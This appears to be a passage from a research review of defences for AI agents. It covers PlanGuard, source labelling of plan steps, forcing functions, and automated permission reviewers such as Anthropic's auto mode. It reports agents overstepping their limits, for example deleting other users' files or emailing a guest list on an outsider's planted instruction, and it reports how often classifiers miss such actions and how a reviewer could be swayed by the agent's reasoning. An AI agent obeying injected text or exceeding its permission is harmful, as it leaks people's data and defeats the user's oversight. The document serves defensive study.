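PlanGuard, which Gong and Deng (2026) present in *PlanGuard*, compares the agent's actions with a second plan that outside text could not influence. CaMeL also makes a plan from the request alone, but it carries that plan out. PlanGuard lets the agent work in its usual way and uses the second plan only as a check:

1. A separate planner receives the user's request and a description of the available tools, but nothing the agent has read. It lists the actions it expects the task to need.
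2. PlanGuard intercepts each action the agent tries to take. If the action exactly matches one on the list, it goes ahead.
3. If the action uses a tool that isn't on the list, PlanGuard blocks it.
4. If the tool is on the list but the details differ, another language model judges whether the difference is harmless. For example, the planner may have written "last_week" where the agent wrote "lastweek".

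Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on 1,054 attacks, using an agent they had told to obey any command in the material it read. Without PlanGuard, 72.8% of the attacks succeeded, and with it none did. PlanGuard wrongly blocked 1.49% of harmless actions, but without its final step it would have blocked 27% of them in one part of the test and 38% in the other. PlanGuard can add two calls to a language model, which makes the agent slower and more expensive to run.

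These results are less reassuring for step seven. The test drew on 17 tools for users' tasks and 62 for attacks, so PlanGuard could stop many attacks just by detecting an unexpected tool. But the event task needs email to send the speakers their agenda. If email is on the planner's list, PlanGuard can stop the outsider only if its language model identifies the recipient as wrong. Gong and Deng acknowledge this weakness for requests such as "Pay the bill in the email", where the planner has the instruction to pay but not the payee or the amount.

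The model that makes this judgment also reads the agent's reasoning, which an attacker's text may have influenced. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its auto mode classifier because the agent might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision.

### Showing where each step came from

The agent's software could show the original text beside each step of the plan. For step seven, the user might see:

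| Version | Source shown beside step seven | What the user might notice |
|---|---|---|
| The colleague asked for the list | Your colleague: "Send the agency the guest list" | The step matches the request |
| The agent misread the note | Your colleague: "Get the agency the list" | The note doesn't say which list |
| An outsider planted the request | A supplier's message pasted below your colleague's email, with the outsider's address | A supplier has no obvious reason to ask for guests' names |

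This would give the user information they need to spot the mistake in both bad versions. It would help even more if the display also showed whether the address matched one in the user's contacts, a check similar to the one in SA-CUA.

A note about where a step came from has to be specific. Saying that step seven came from "your colleague's email" would be accurate in all three versions, but it would make the outsider's request look more trustworthy. IntentFlow's tests included 40 attacks in which a trusted document contained a passage from someone else. A check that gave the whole document one label let all 40 through, while IntentFlow stopped them all.

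Software should also copy the source text directly, because an agent that has read the outsider's line might describe it as a request from the colleague. Software can easily trace an exact email address by searching for the same characters. A step that the agent has reworded or combined from several passages is much harder to trace, and software may only be able to show that the agent read the email before writing the step.

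Approval could then label as trusted only the steps the user recognizes. If step seven stays untrusted, the agent can start on the others while the user calls the colleague to get the agency's real address. The user can then give one-time approval to send this file to that address.

Details the agent later fills in from outside documents, such as the account number for the deposit, should stay untrusted even if the step itself is trusted.

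Users would have to read more and make more decisions, and busy users may approve everything anyway. We also don't know how much people would notice. Ameur and colleagues tested automatic checks on sources with simulated users, so their results don't show whether people make better decisions when they can see where a step came from.

### Making the user think before agreeing

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think about a decision before they can complete it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

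Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people did as follows:

| | Followed the AI's wrong choice | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the suggestion immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Used a forcing design | 48% | 27% |
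| Had no AI | – | 49% |

The forcing designs helped on the questions the AI got wrong, but people still did much better on those questions without the AI. Across all questions, people did about equally well with and without forcing (57% and 56%). They found the forcing designs more complex, and tended to do worse on the questions the AI got wrong when they liked the system more. The three forcing designs performed similarly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

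Ghosh and colleagues tried the idea in their experiment with writing plans. After seeing a plan and draft, one group of participants had to say what a step assumed, a second had to consider what would happen if an important step changed or failed, and a third answered both questions. A fourth group just clicked "Proceed".

The people who considered assumptions relied least on flawed plans, but the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the people who considered a change or failure, not with those who answered no question. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group had less than half the no-question group's odds of giving accurate feedback. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that a question about assumptions will make approval more reliable. Participants found the question about a change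 or failure more helpful, so users' preferences may not identify the design that works.

Forcing functions could address inattention and the habit of accepting defaults, but they can't supply missing facts. A user asked "What does step seven assume?" might wonder whether the agency is real, and would still need to call someone to find out. The wording of the question could also mislead the user. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, a language model wrote the possible assumptions for participants to choose from. If an agent did this after reading the outsider's line, it might offer "The agency needs the names to check guests in" and give the user a reason to approve.

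It would be more useful to ask the user, before the agent makes a plan, who may receive the guests' names. Answering would make the user think, and the answer would give the software a limit to check. But someone would have to know that the names will matter before any agent has read the email, and asking about everything that might matter would soon become tedious.

### Leaving more decisions to an automated reviewer

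Another approach is to ask users for approval less often and let an automated reviewer handle the other requests. This addresses the fatigue that Anthropic's testers showed.

Anthropic's auto mode lets agents read files, and edit files inside the user's project, without review. A classifier checks most other actions in two stages. The first stage is quick and leans toward blocking. In Anthropic's early tests, it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, so a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one blocks. Together, the two stages blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, but they missed 17% of the actions in which an agent had overstepped, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone.

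Anthropic later had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether the agent was about to make code public, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks Apollo had kept secret, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, so it hadn't just learned to recognize particular examples. The attacks were deliberately difficult, and Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

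The results are much worse when a request leaves the limits unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests with clear goals but deliberately vague limits. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far. One reason was that 36.8% of all actions were file edits inside the project, which the classifier doesn't review. But the classifier also let through 70.3% of the overreaching actions it did review, and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

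These figures don't contradict Anthropic's, because the requests were so different. The 128 tasks that Yang and colleagues used also came from AmPermBench, and they found that the reviewers in newer versions of three products still approved most of the actions that went too far:

| Reviewer | Approved, of actions that went too far | Blocked, of acceptable actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
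| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say whose. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files. When the agent tried to delete someone else's, the reviewer approved. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke rules that were in neither the request nor anything the agent had read.

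A reviewer can often tell from an action itself that it is dangerous. Deleting files may be irreversible, and emailing a guest list sends personal data out of the company. Whether the user wants the action is a separate fact, which may be known only to the user. A reviewer that doesn't know about an earlier agreement to use an agency might block the email the user wants, and one that assumes such an agreement might let the outsider's email through.

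Using a stronger model doesn't solve this. When Yang and colleagues sent the same actions to stronger models, Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more of them. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and the software treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 acceptable actions from another test, up from 23.

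Giving reviewers more information helped only when the request stated the limits on what the agent could do. In a comparison of nine models, when the request didn't state those limits, reviewers missed 58% of overreaching actions without the agent's tool results and 62% with them. When it did, they missed 9% without the tool results and 2% with them. Details such as who owned a file became useful only when the reviewer knew that ownership mattered.

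In the products' own reviewers, stating the limits cut the miss rate to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code, and between 20% and 26% for Codex. It also made all three block fewer acceptable actions. Some failures remained because Codex weighs permission against risk. Of 30 medium-risk actions that it rated as poorly authorized, it approved 16, usually because it rated the effects as small or reversible. That may be reasonable for a calendar entry, but it means Codex doesn't always enforce a limit the user stated.

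Yang and colleagues recommend asking the user when the limits are unclear, but they didn't measure how often this would interrupt people. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves. It has also made some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, impossible to approve in auto mode. Users who want to take one of these actions have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

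### Research designs and products

Few products offer anything like the more precise designs proposed in research. In a July 2026 review, Michael and Roesner compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents. They looked for systems that required little of users, expressed permissions in a formal language, and enforced them without relying on an AI's judgment. None of the 21 fully met all three criteria. Prudentia came close, but it still relied heavily on users to approve actions.

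The commercial agents mostly offered either frequent prompts or an AI reviewer that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and users had no apparent way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which used a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking. These tests took place in May and June 2026, and the products may have changed since.

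Only six of the 21 research systems clearly let users edit permissions later, while most of the five products did. Even so, Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork to withdraw an old session's access to a folder. Being able to withdraw approval matters for a plan because the user may learn something after giving it. If the colleague calls to say that there is no agency, the user needs to be able to cancel step seven before the agent reaches it.

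Michael and Roesner found that research systems with security labels often let users label their own requests but not outside data or tools. The missing labels are the ones that would help most with outside text. Without them, a user who trusts the colleague's list but not the supplier's message below it can't tell the system so.

### Proposals that all three views could accept

The three views disagree about what an approved plan is, but they agree on more when it comes to improving approval:

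| Proposal | Approval makes the plan the user's | Approval can launder an attacker's goal | Approval covers what the user understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user states limits before seeing the plan | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| The plan shows where each step came from | Accept | Accept, if software records the source | Accept |
| Approval relabels only chosen steps | Accept, if the user can choose them all | Accept, if the details are checked separately | Accept, if the user understands the chosen steps |
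| The user answers a question before approving | Probably unnecessary | Little help without independent facts | Accept, if it improves understanding |
| An automated reviewer can block actions | Accept, if the user can overrule it | Accept, if approval of the plan doesn't bind it | Accept, if it asks when unsure |

Having users state their limits before they see the plan has the broadest appeal. People who consider the user the authority on the plan should welcome a limit in the user's own words. People worried about laundering get a standard that the plan did not shape. Those who care about understanding can usually assume that users understand what they wrote.

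Showing sources should be almost as uncontroversial, since it takes no decision away from the user. The disagreement is about what the software should do after the user has seen the source and approved the step. On the first view, it should treat step seven as the user's instruction. Someone worried about laundering would want the software to allow one email to one address and keep asking about anything else that came from the same message.

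An automated reviewer is easiest to accept as an extra check. It becomes more controversial when it decides what the user's approval permits, because the three views disagree about this.

These proposals could work together in the event example. The user tells the agent, "Work through this list, but ask me before sending guests' names to anyone outside the company." The agent drafts its ten steps, and the software marks step seven for separate approval. The user sees the supplier's message next to that step, along with an address that isn't in their contacts. They approve the other nine steps and call the colleague, who has never heard of the agency.
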